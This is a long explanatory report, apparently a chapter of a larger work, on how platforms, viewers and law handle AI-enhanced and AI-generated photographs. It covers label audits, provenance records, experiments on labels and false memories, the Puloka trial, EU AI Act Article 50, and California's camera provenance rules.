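*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of TikTok's results contained AI imagery, and around half of those had a label. Instagram's results included just 13 posts with AI imagery, of which three (23 per cent) had a label. Instagram's website did not show the label at the time, but it did by August 2026.

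Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts in August 2026 and had experts examine 500 of them. Among the 400 posts from searches on subjects such as war, floods and politics, they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated content that viewers could take for genuine. Of these, 14 (33 per cent) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 20 and 48 per cent from sampling error alone. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found a visible label on 16.5 per cent of the AI-generated misinformation in its sample.

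These rates are much lower than the 61 per cent in the upload test. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that people who post openly about AI are less likely to remove the signals and more likely to label the post themselves. Labels were indeed more common on posts they found with keywords such as "madewithai". An upload test with untouched files measures how the system works when everyone cooperates, so it provides little evidence about posts by people who want to deceive.

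### Labels on the wrong pictures

In 2024 Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label, and photographers complained when it appeared on real photographs that they had only retouched. Meta's systems looked for AI signals in the metadata, and editing programs could write such a signal even for a small correction. In July Meta renamed the label "AI info", and it later made the notice less prominent for content that people had only edited with AI, not generated by it.

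The new name, "AI info", was accurate for more pictures because it was less specific. It can apply to both a picture of an invented event and a portrait with skin blemishes removed, and viewers have to open the label to learn more. Making the notice less prominent for edited pictures spares photographers an unfair label, but it also makes a changed letter on a shop sign easier to miss.

C2PA has separate codes for generated and AI-enhanced pictures, but software can still confuse the two. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gives a worked example in which an AI tool enhances an existing picture, but the entry for the enhancement uses the code for fully generated content. A separate entry shows that the tool started from an existing file. A platform that searched only for the code could repeat Meta's mistake.

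The same guidance describes how a record can mark the regions that AI modified, and Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show those regions. An outline around the letters on the shop sign would help the friend far more than a notice about the whole picture.

In May 2026, YouTube announced a detector that automatically labels AI-generated videos. The Washington Times (2026) reports that creators can change the result if they think it is wrong. They cannot remove the label if YouTube's own AI tools made the video or if metadata shows that it is fully AI-generated. Letting creators change the result protects them from the detector's mistakes, but it also lets a dishonest creator remove a correct label from a video that has lost its metadata.

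Outside auditors have trouble counting false labels. In the sample of 500, five posts had a platform label even though the experts found no clear sign of AI. The labels may have been wrong, or the platforms may have had metadata that the experts could not see.

### Testing a camera's own enhancement

The upload tests by the Washington Post, Indicator, and Rijsbosch and colleagues all used fully synthetic files, so their percentages do not apply to enhanced photographs. A platform that labels every Gemini image may have no label for a photograph in which a phone drew three letters. It may also have decided not to label such pictures after complaints like those Meta received.

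The studies of public posts are even less suited to finding camera enhancement. Rijsbosch and colleagues treated minor corrections and rescaling as standard edits, and counted a post as manipulated only if they saw clear signs of it, so a photograph in which the camera had cleanly drawn the wrong letter would pass as ordinary.

To audit provenance records, testers could photograph signs both close up and with zoom, using several phones, as in a test for invented detail. They would send the zoomed photographs through messaging apps and platforms, then note whether each record survived, how many actions it took to see a notice, and whether the notice mentioned AI. Comparing the letters in each zoomed photograph with those in the close-up would show which notices accompanied a real error. A notice that appeared on every zoomed photograph would not help people tell which ones had errors.

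## Studies of viewers: what people prefer and what labels do

Many people like what phone software does to their pictures, so a notice about invented detail will often reach viewers who have no complaint. The notice should tell them what the software changed without making them doubt the parts that are accurate. Researchers have tested labels on tens of thousands of people, but they used synthetic news pictures, altered posts or text, so the results apply only partly to phone photographs.

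### Brighter pictures win votes

Since 2018 the YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee has asked the public to compare phone photographs without knowing which phone took them. In the first test, people on Twitter and Instagram voted on pairs of photographs in a knockout contest between 16 phones. Brownlee concluded that voters picked the brightest pictures with the most contrast nine times out of ten, even when these were less sharp or accurate, according to Levytam's *iPhone XS, iPhone X, Pixel 3 Knocked Out In First Round* (2018). PetaPixel's *Annual ‘Blind Smartphone Test’ Proves that the Brighter Photo Always Wins Online* (2019) reached the same conclusion about the next year's vote. By 2020 the test had 20 phones and more than 10 million votes, according to PetaPixel's *Results From This Blind Smartphone Camera Test Will Surprise You* (2020), though Brownlee called it "the opposite of a scientific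 test".

A knockout can eliminate a good camera early if it happens to meet a better one. The 2023 test used ratings instead, as 9to5Google's *Pixel 7a, 8 Pro, and Fold sweep blind camera test* describes. Voters chose between pairs of pictures from 20 phones, taken in daylight, at night and in portrait mode, and their choices gave each phone an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have. In the standard formula, the chance that phone A beats phone B is

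1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a phone's rating. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

Such a rating measures how often people prefer a phone's pictures but not why. The phones differed in colour and sharpness as well as brightness, and nobody varied brightness alone. The better-controlled studies of colour described earlier also found that people liked some exaggeration. Voters also had no accurate record of the scene, so even 10 million votes don't show that a phone's pictures are faithful. A thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer likewise doesn't show that the answer is faithful.

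The votes give phone makers a reason to brighten pictures, but they provide little evidence about how viewers judge invented detail. Brownlee posed for all three scenes in 2023, so voters were not comparing details such as distant lettering.

### Liking a picture and accepting its alteration

Someone can like a picture but object after learning how the phone made it. Researchers could measure this effect by collecting votes, revealing which pictures contained invented detail, and asking people to vote again. The blind tests did not include a second vote.

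*I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026) comes closer, because its participants edited their own photographs with generative AI and so knew the images had been altered. One woman asked the software to arrange "Happy Birthday" balloons. The software misspelled "Birthday" and changed background details she had not mentioned. She liked the result, said it matched the scene in her memory better, and gave it four out of five for realness. Participants' most common reason for editing was to strengthen a mood or feeling.

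Her picture had become more faithful to memory but less faithful to the sensor data and the scene. Participants accepted edits mainly when the software had done what they intended. Automatic enhancement changes pictures without such a request, so they may not accept it as readily.

Participants in the interview study *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) considered 15 AI techniques and judged alterations by their purpose and their effect on the information in the picture. When they took the role of a news editor, one wanted stronger labels for realistic images, and another proposed a large, faint watermark across a picture of war. Participants' views on when to disclose AI depended on the context and were open to change. People who reason like this would probably accept a model sharpening a leaf but object to the same model changing a letter in a piece of text.

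These two studies examine individual reactions closely, but neither estimates how many phone owners would accept invented detail. Android Authority's readers were split over moon photographs, which suggests that people disagree about this, at least among those who follow phone news.

### Edited pictures and false memories

The woman with the balloons said the edited picture matched her memory, but an edit can change what people remember. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested this with 200 Americans in four groups of 50. The team included Elizabeth Loftus, a pioneer of research on false memories.

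Participants first spent two minutes looking at 24 unedited photographs, including daily life, news and documentary scenes. They then played Pac-Man for two minutes before seeing a second set of images. The control group saw the same photographs again. A second group saw the set after the researchers had altered 12 of the photographs with Photoshop's AI, for example by changing a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. A third group saw five-second AI videos made from the unedited photographs, and a fourth saw videos made from the edited set. Participants then answered a question about each original photograph, with the key detail masked.

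The table shows the average number of wrong answers about the 12 photographs that had edited versions. The researchers counted each wrong answer as a false memory, and counted "unsure" answers separately.

| Second set | False memories out of 12 | Relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited photographs (control) | 2.3 | 1.00 |
| Videos of unedited photographs | 2.8 | 1.25 |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.8 | 1.67 |
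| Videos of AI-edited photographs | 4.6 | 2.05 |

Both kinds of edited material clearly increased false memories compared with the control group. The groups remembered the 12 unedited photographs about equally well, so a difference in general memory does not explain the result. People who saw videos of edited pictures were also more confident in their false memories (5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.5 in the control group).

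All groups saw the label "AI-enhanced image" with the second set, so the experiment cannot show whether the label reduced false memories, only that it did not prevent them. The label also did not specify what the AI had changed, so participants could not have used it to correct a particular detail.

Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to phones. Participants recalled photographs rather than events they had lived through, and answered within minutes of seeing the second set. Some may have confused the two sets. Many edits were much larger than a phone's automatic changes. Adding or removing objects, the kind of edit closest to a wrong letter on a sign, raised the rate of false memories only from 16 to 21 per cent in still pictures. Changing the surroundings, such as the time of day, raised it from 10 to 25 per cent. These changes are closer to a night mode that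 brightens a dark street. The breakdown by type of edit was exploratory, and each category included only a few pictures.

In other ways, ordinary phone use could carry more risk than the experiment. An owner may look at an enhanced holiday picture for years without seeing the original, whereas the participants had all seen it a few minutes earlier. Nobody has yet tested whether zoom or night mode changes what photographers remember.

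### Enhanced footage in a murder trial

In *State of Washington v. Puloka*, prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a 2021 shooting at a bar near Seattle. A bystander's iPhone had recorded about ten seconds of blurry video, which was already in evidence. The defence also wanted to show the jury a version that its expert had enlarged and sharpened with Topaz Video AI. The expert was a videographer and filmmaker with no forensic training, according to Criminal Legal News.

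According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the prosecution's expert said that the enhanced version had 16 times as many pixels as the original, and that the software had added information and altered shapes and colours. The increase in pixels is the same as in the earlier sign example, where 15 pixels became 240. The defence expert admitted not knowing which videos the model had trained on or whether it used generative AI.

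Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the AI-enhanced video on 29 March 2024. Under the Frye test, a party that relies on a novel scientific technique must show that the relevant experts generally accept it. The judge took the relevant experts to be forensic video analysts, who had not reviewed the tool and could not reproduce its results. Gizmodo quotes his objection to "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) reports that he also expected the video to muddle eyewitness testimony, a concern that the memory experiment gives some support.

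This was one trial court's decision and does not bind courts elsewhere. It also depended on the defence's failure to provide support such as articles or earlier rulings in favour of the technique, so an enhancement method with published tests might fare better. The objections to opacity and to results that others cannot reproduce would also apply to a phone's generative zoom if its maker kept the training secret.

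The court could exclude the enhanced video and still use the original, an option that later viewers of a phone picture may lack. The iPhone had already processed that "unaltered" original, and the parties treated whatever the phone delivered as the source. If a phone invented detail while recording, viewers might have no earlier version to consult and no reason to ask for one.

### When a label lowers belief in something true

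A useful label should lower belief in false content without doing the same to true content. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested the effect of labels on belief in false content in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025). In two experiments, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's claim.

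In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, this moves a typical viewer from the 50th to about the 44th percentile of people who saw no label. The label had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

Every image in those experiments was misleading, so any increase in doubt was an improvement. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) added true claims and human-made photographs. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union, with six for each combination of true or false claim and human-made or AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw some labels in the wrong places.

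Labels helped participants reject false claims illustrated with AI images, raising the rejection rate from 82.1 to 84.9 per cent. But the groups shown labels were also less likely than the control group to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made photographs. They apparently took the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, although it described only how the image was made.

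To measure how well people told true claims from false ones, the researchers used

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of true claims a person believed, F is the share of false claims the person believed, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. The average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone with no general leaning towards belief or disbelief, that is a drop from about 59 to 58 per cent correct. The loss is tiny, but a safeguard against misinformation should have produced a gain.

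The researchers could not find enough true posts with AI images, so they wrote true captions for images taken from false posts. Viewers have some reason to doubt a claim illustrated only by a synthetic image, but less reason to doubt that a shop exists because a phone sharpened the sign in a photo of it.

Other studies also found that labels reduce belief in true content. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a study of 11,044 people, labels made participants less willing to believe and share political posts with AI-generated images, even when the claims were true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a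 third as large as that of labelling a headline false. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found the same effect with a news article, and no significant difference between one-sided and balanced versions.

Experiments on labels have had mixed results. In *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images changed people's beliefs about who or what had made the images, but not whether they thought the images were true. The Debrief reports an experiment with more than 400 participants in which an AI label made false science posts seem more credible and accurate ones less so. The preprint *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) covers messages about four policies, including geoengineering and drug imports. Hedrih (2026), describing the study in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that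 most of the more than 1,500 Americans surveyed believed the labels they saw. The messages still shifted their views by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no difference to that shift.

The worry about true content is therefore well supported, though the effect is usually small and does not appear in every test. None of these experiments used a true photograph with one enhanced region, which is the case that matters most for phones.

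### Provenance panels and broken records

A panel that shows a picture's history gives viewers more information than a two-word label. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) tested such panels on 595 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated nine images and videos in an imitation Twitter feed, then rated them again in a version where clicking an icon opened a panel based on the C2PA standard. The panel showed details such as who had signed the file and how it had been edited.

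The panels worked well on two deceptive composites, pictures combined from several sources. Agreement with the false claims about them fell by 0.92 and 0.82 points on a five-point scale. For honest items whose records were in order, agreement with the true claims changed little or rose slightly.

For about half the participants, the researchers marked some records as incomplete or invalid. Agreement with true claims fell by 0.45 points when the record was incomplete and by 1.24 when it was invalid. An invalid record therefore reduced belief in an honest item more than a record exposing the deception reduced belief in a deceptive composite. Some of the drop could come from participants rating everything twice, but people who saw the same news article with an ordinary record lost much less trust in it.

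Many participants confused the credibility of the record with that of the picture. The researchers left the two warnings unexplained to imitate a first encounter. An invalid record can indicate tampering, but the audits of everyday use showed that ordinary recompression can also break the link between a record and its picture. An app that displayed such a broken link in red could discredit a genuine photograph.

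### Trust in pictures without a label

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested whether labelling some pictures makes the unlabelled ones more believable. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with images that AI had generated or altered. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

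Both labels lowered the ratings of labelled images by about 0.09. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and only the increase for real photographs was clearly different from zero. If that pattern holds, much of the extra trust goes to real photographs, where it is warranted, but Pawelczyk and colleagues caution that their study was too small to settle this.

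*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that unlabelled content seemed more authentic when only some content had labels. In *It Works When It Works*, the overall change was close to zero because seeing labels suggested that unlabelled images were authentic but also made people more sceptical in general.

The German figures allow a rough estimate of how many labels a platform needs before they do more good than harm. Suppose that a share c of false AI images carries a label. Each labelled image loses 0.091 in perceived authenticity, the researchers' preferred estimate, and each unlabelled one gains 0.019. On average, labels lower belief in the false images if

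0.091c > 0.019(1 − c)

which is true when c is above about 17 per cent. Platforms had labelled a third of the deepfakes in the August 2026 sample described earlier, so by this estimate the labels still helped. The calculation assumes that the size of the gain does not depend on how many images have labels, and it leaves out the harm to true content.

Enhanced phone photographs could fall below that share, because few show a notice where people view them. Google signs ordinary photographs partly to avoid this problem, but a signature hidden in an information panel is unlikely to change what viewers infer from a missing label.

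### What a meaningful notice must do

A notice should appear where people judge the picture. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, tested several label designs in an imitation Facebook feed. Small labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing, and full-screen labels worked best. A few of Feng and colleagues' participants said they would have missed the provenance icon if the researchers had not introduced it beforehand. Many people in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups had not noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them. These findings support making a notice prominent. Putting a line beside the photograph is an inference from them, made because a full-screen warning on every zoomed snapshot would be out of proportion.

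A label should also say what changed and how much. Altay and Gilardi traced the distrust of labelled headlines to an assumption that AI had written them entirely, without human supervision. Viewers of a phone picture might likewise take "AI" to mean that the whole scene is synthetic. In Feng and colleagues' study, several people complained that descriptions such as "combined media" did not make the change clear. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that labels should reflect whether a change matters to viewers, as well as what was done technically. The case for this detail rests on an experiment about headlines, users' comments and reasoning. None of these studies compared a general notice with one that identified the altered region.

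A notice about routine enhancement should not imply deceit, but the evidence on wording is mixed. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, "manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "AI-generated" by 0.14. In Germany, however, "Misleading" and "AI-generated" had nearly identical effects. In Wittenberg and colleagues' second experiment, the milder description "edited or digitally altered" reduced an image's credibility as much as saying that AI had generated it. Careful wording may limit unwarranted doubt but probably cannot remove it.

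Finally, viewers should be able to see the original. Participants in the provenance study asked to enlarge pictures and compare them with other versions, and the Puloka court could rely on the source video when it rejected the enhanced one. No experiment here measured whether comparing versions improves people's judgement, so this criterion is based on participants' requests and on reasoning. In the memory experiment, people who had seen the original only once, minutes earlier, still adopted details from the edited version, which is another reason to keep the original available.

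### Three notices for one photograph

Suppose the phone has photographed a distant shop sign at 60x zoom, and its software has turned "mail" into "mall". The shop, the street and the colour of the sign are accurate. Three possible notices are:

1. "Edited with AI", in the photograph's information panel.
2. "Warning: manipulated by AI. This image could mislead people", in a banner across the photograph.
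3. "60x zoom: AI filled in lettering and fine texture. Letters may be wrong. Compare with original", beside the photograph, with an outline around the sign and a button that opens the earlier version.

| Criterion | Basis | "Edited with AI" | "Warning" | "AI filled in" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears where people judge the picture | Experiments on prominence, reasoning on placement | No | Yes | Yes |
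| Says what changed and how much | Headline experiment, comments, reasoning | No | No | Mostly |
| Avoids implying deceit | Experiments with mixed results | Probably | No | Probably |
| Offers the original | Comments and reasoning | No | No | Yes |

Few people would open the panel and see "Edited with AI", and those who did could not tell whether the software had removed a speck of dust or generated the whole street. Meta's "AI info" label is vague in the same way.

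The warning has the best experimental support if the only aim is to make people doubt a picture. Wittenberg and colleagues found the largest drop in belief, 0.34 standard deviations, with a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people. But their images showed events that never happened. On the shop photograph, the same label would make viewers doubt the street and the shop too, and would make it look as if the photographer had deceived someone by using the zoom.

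The third notice gives viewers reason to doubt the lettering. Its main risk is that viewers may place more trust in whatever lies outside the outline. The brickwork next to the sign may be invented too, so the notice also mentions fine texture. Some of Feng and colleagues' participants wanted a notice they could take in at a glance, which would be easier with a shorter one. "Software filled in" might cause less unwarranted doubt than "AI filled in", but avoiding the word "AI" could strike people as evasive, and nobody has tested either version.

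The notice can say only that letters may be wrong, because the phone cannot identify which ones are. People would probably stop reading the notice if it appeared on every zoomed photograph, so it should appear only when the software has filled in text or other informative detail. The button also works only if the original is included when the owner shares the file.

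## What the law requires to be disclosed

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires a phone maker that sells in the EU to mark a photograph if its software has generated or manipulated the content beyond ordinary editing. Only software needs to be able to read the mark, so the maker can comply without showing the viewer anything. The article does not mention cameras, and whether it covers detail that the software invents depends mainly on two loosely worded exceptions.

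### Marks that software can read

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic images, sound, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". A provider is the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. For camera software, this is normally the phone maker, wherever it is based.

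Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a picture can count as synthetic even if AI made only part of it. The guidelines exclude simple data processing and plain recordings of the physical world from this duty, which presumably exempts demosaicing by interpolation and averaging a burst of photos.

Providers must also offer a way to check for the mark. Article 50 requires them to inform people no later than their first exposure to the content, but for these marks the Commission interprets first exposure as the moment someone decides to verify a picture and opens a detection tool. A friend who receives a zoomed photograph and suspects nothing has no reason to open the tool, so the mark does not inform them.

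The law also does not require the maker to keep a full history of the picture. Apple's Reference Image gives viewers a less processed version for comparison, which the law does not require either. Reference Image would not satisfy Article 50(2) by itself, because the mark has to be on the altered picture.

Two exceptions matter for cameras. One covers AI that performs "an assistive function for standard editing". The Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. The other covers AI that does not substantially alter the input data "or the semantics thereof". The Commission considers an alteration substantial if it significantly changes either the data or their meaning, so changing a few pixels can be enough if that changes a word.

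The Commission's examples of exempt changes include noise reduction, sharpening, red-eye removal and "pixel filling" for clarity. They also include colourising a black-and-white picture, which requires the software to invent the colours, so invention alone does not trigger the duty to mark. Changes that require a mark include adding or removing objects in a way that alters the meaning, replacing a face, and brightening or darkening a scene so much that its message changes.

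These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When the duties began

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. Newer systems had to comply from the start. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026.

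The Xiaomi phones added craters to pictures of the sun on 12 August, ten days after Article 50 took effect. Because the phones were already on sale, their maker could still use the transitional period. That period would not cover the same pictures taken today. The duty applies to systems regardless of when they first went on sale, so makers may have to update the camera software on older phones.

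The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. A phone maker with a turnover of 100 billion euros could be fined up to 3 billion euros. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone affected can complain to them.

### Labels that people can see

Article 50(4) requires visible disclosure only for some content and only from deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system professionally. They must label deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Viewers must be able to notice the label without using a tool or taking any special action, so a notice in an information panel would not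 be enough.

The Act exempts purely personal use, so someone who photographs a shop sign on holiday and posts the picture has no such duty. An estate agent who uses the same phone to photograph a house for sale is a deployer, and so is a newspaper whose staff photographer uses it. A newspaper that only prints a reader's enhanced photograph is not a deployer, because it did not decide to use the AI.

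The definition does not require an intention to deceive, so it could apply to a professional who does not know that the phone changed a letter. The Commission excludes minor technical changes, including noise removal and cosmetic enhancement, if they have little effect on whether a picture seems authentic or truthful. It is stricter about substantial edits to background details in news photographs.

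Platforms that only distribute other people's pictures have neither duty. The European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but they do not breach Article 50 if they remove a provenance record from an upload. They may have duties under other laws, such as the Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risks for very large platforms.

### What the code of practice adds

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one voluntary way to comply with Article 50. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate. It has no rules specifically for cameras or photo enhancement, so a maker that signs it still has to work out which of its features fall under Article 50.

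For images that require marking, signatories must normally use two marks: signed metadata stating that AI generated or manipulated the content, and an invisible watermark. Together, the marks should survive ordinary handling such as recompression and screenshots, as far as technically feasible. Signatories must also provide a detection tool, generally free of charge, and make their detection systems work with those of other providers by 2 February 2027.

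Under the code, the details most useful to a viewer of an enhanced photograph are optional. The code encourages signatories to record what kind of operation the AI performed, and allows detection tools to show which parts of the picture it changed, but requires neither. A signatory could therefore comply by recording that AI manipulated the photograph, without indicating whether it altered foliage or lettering.

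For visible labels, the code offers an icon with the letters "AI" and the word "modified" or "generated". In user tests for the EU, icons with such a word were clearer and more noticeable. Deployers may also state what was modified, for example that AI altered a face, but this too is optional.

Google announced in July that it would sign the code of practice (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). The European Commission's list of signatories in September included Google and Lenovo, but not Apple, Samsung or Xiaomi. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties, but they must show that their own methods are adequate. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* warns that they may also receive more requests for information.

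### California's rules for cameras

California regulates cameras directly through Assembly Bill 853, signed in October 2025, which amended the state's AI Transparency Act to cover "capture devices", including phones with cameras. It applies to devices first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028. Their makers must give users the option of including a hidden record in each file, and must switch it on by default. The record includes the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time when the device created or altered the content. Makers must comply only as far as this is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards.

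From 1 January 2027, the same bill requires large online platforms to check the content they distribute for standard provenance data. They must let users see whether the data indicate that the content came from a camera or from generative AI, and must not knowingly remove the data when keeping them is feasible. This addresses the loss of records that auditors found on social platforms, a problem on which the EU's Article 50 encourages action but does not require it.

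California's camera rule does not require the camera's record to describe what the software did. A photograph that correctly shows the word "mail" and one in which the software invented "mall" could carry the same maker, model and time. The rule therefore helps to establish which device produced a picture, but is much less useful for judging how faithful the picture is.

### Noise, craters and letters

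The table applies the EU rules to the main examples. Where the Commission has not addressed a case, the entry is an inference from its guidelines.

| Change | Must the maker mark it? | Must a professional user label it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise removal | No, unless it changes the meaning | No, in ordinary cases |
| Craters added to the real moon | Undecided | Probably not |
| Craters added to the sun | Probably | Depends on whether viewers could be misled |
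| Letter changed by generative zoom | Probably, but open to dispute | Depends on the use and the audience |

Noise removal is the clearest case because the Commission names it as exempt from both duties. However, the marking exemption applies only if the meaning and substance stay the same. If noise removal erased a scratch from a photo of a hired car, the photo would no longer show what an insurer needed to know, and the maker could not rely on the Commission's example alone.

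Craters added to a photo of the real moon are harder to classify. Samsung could argue that the sharpened image still shows the moon and that the engine only fills in pixels for clarity, as the Commission's example allows. But standard editing excludes generating new content, and the grey-square experiment suggests that the engine can generate it. Samsung has a better defence under the alteration exception, because roughly correct craters do not change the meaning of a moon photo. A court could still find the change to the data substantial in itself.

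When the same kind of software adds craters to the sun, it misrepresents the object and the event, so the alteration exception probably does not apply. But a phone makes this mistake only when it misidentifies the sun as the moon, so it cannot apply different rules to the two. To be sure of marking the bad pictures, a maker would have to mark every picture to which its software adds lunar texture. The separate requirement for a visible label might not apply, because craters on the sun look so obviously wrong that the picture might not "falsely appear" truthful, at least to adults.

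The exception might cover the changed letter, even though this seems to be the easiest case for requiring a mark because "mall" and "mail" mean different things. The exception compares the output with the input data, not with the sign in the square. If the input was a smudge that fitted either word, the maker could argue that the software did not change its meaning. The sensor standard of faithfulness has the same weakness.

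The better reading is that the software has added meaning, because the input had no definite word and the output has one. The editing exception does not apply either, because a newly drawn letter is new content. The duty to disclose would then apply even when the software guessed "mail" correctly. That may seem excessive for an accurate picture, but it gives the maker a rule that can be programmed into a phone without a way to detect wrong guesses.

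The full exception, as Search Engine Journal quotes it, refers to input data "provided by the deployer", and a person taking holiday photographs is not a deployer under the Act. Read literally, the alteration exception might never apply to that person's photographs, and even trivial changes would be exempt only if they counted as standard editing. The Commission does not appear to read it so narrowly. It says that makers' duties continue when customers use a system privately, and it does not limit its examples of minor alterations to professionals.

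A newspaper would have a much stronger duty to label the "mall" photograph when using it to report what the sign said than when using it to illustrate a story about the weather.

### Claims in camera advertising

The European Commission notes that Article 50 leaves two older EU consumer protection directives in force. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading claims and omissions about a product's main characteristics, and the Consumer Rights Directive requires sellers to explain those characteristics before a sale. The Commission adds that AI may be an essential characteristic of an AI-driven service, such as a chatbot subscription. Extending this to a phone's camera is an inference, but buyers often choose phones for their cameras, and both directives cover goods as well as services.

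An advertisement that shows a detailed moon beside the words "100x zoom" could mislead even if the phone produced the picture. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers even accurate information if the overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer. The complaint would be that the advertisement credits the lens with detail that came from a model's training. Samsung's denial that it overlays an image would not address that complaint.

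The maker's best defence is that customers get what the advertisement shows, since they can point the phone at the moon and get a similar picture. The directive also requires that the misleading impression be likely to affect a decision such as whether to buy. Android Authority's split poll suggests that some buyers would not care, but Xiaomi's account of customers reacting badly to AI promotion suggests that others would. That account could make it harder for a company to argue that the use of AI is irrelevant to buyers.

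The defence would be much weaker for an advertisement that promised legible signs or number plates at a distance. A buyer who zoomed in on an unfamiliar sign might see the wrong letters, which would not be what the advertisement promised.
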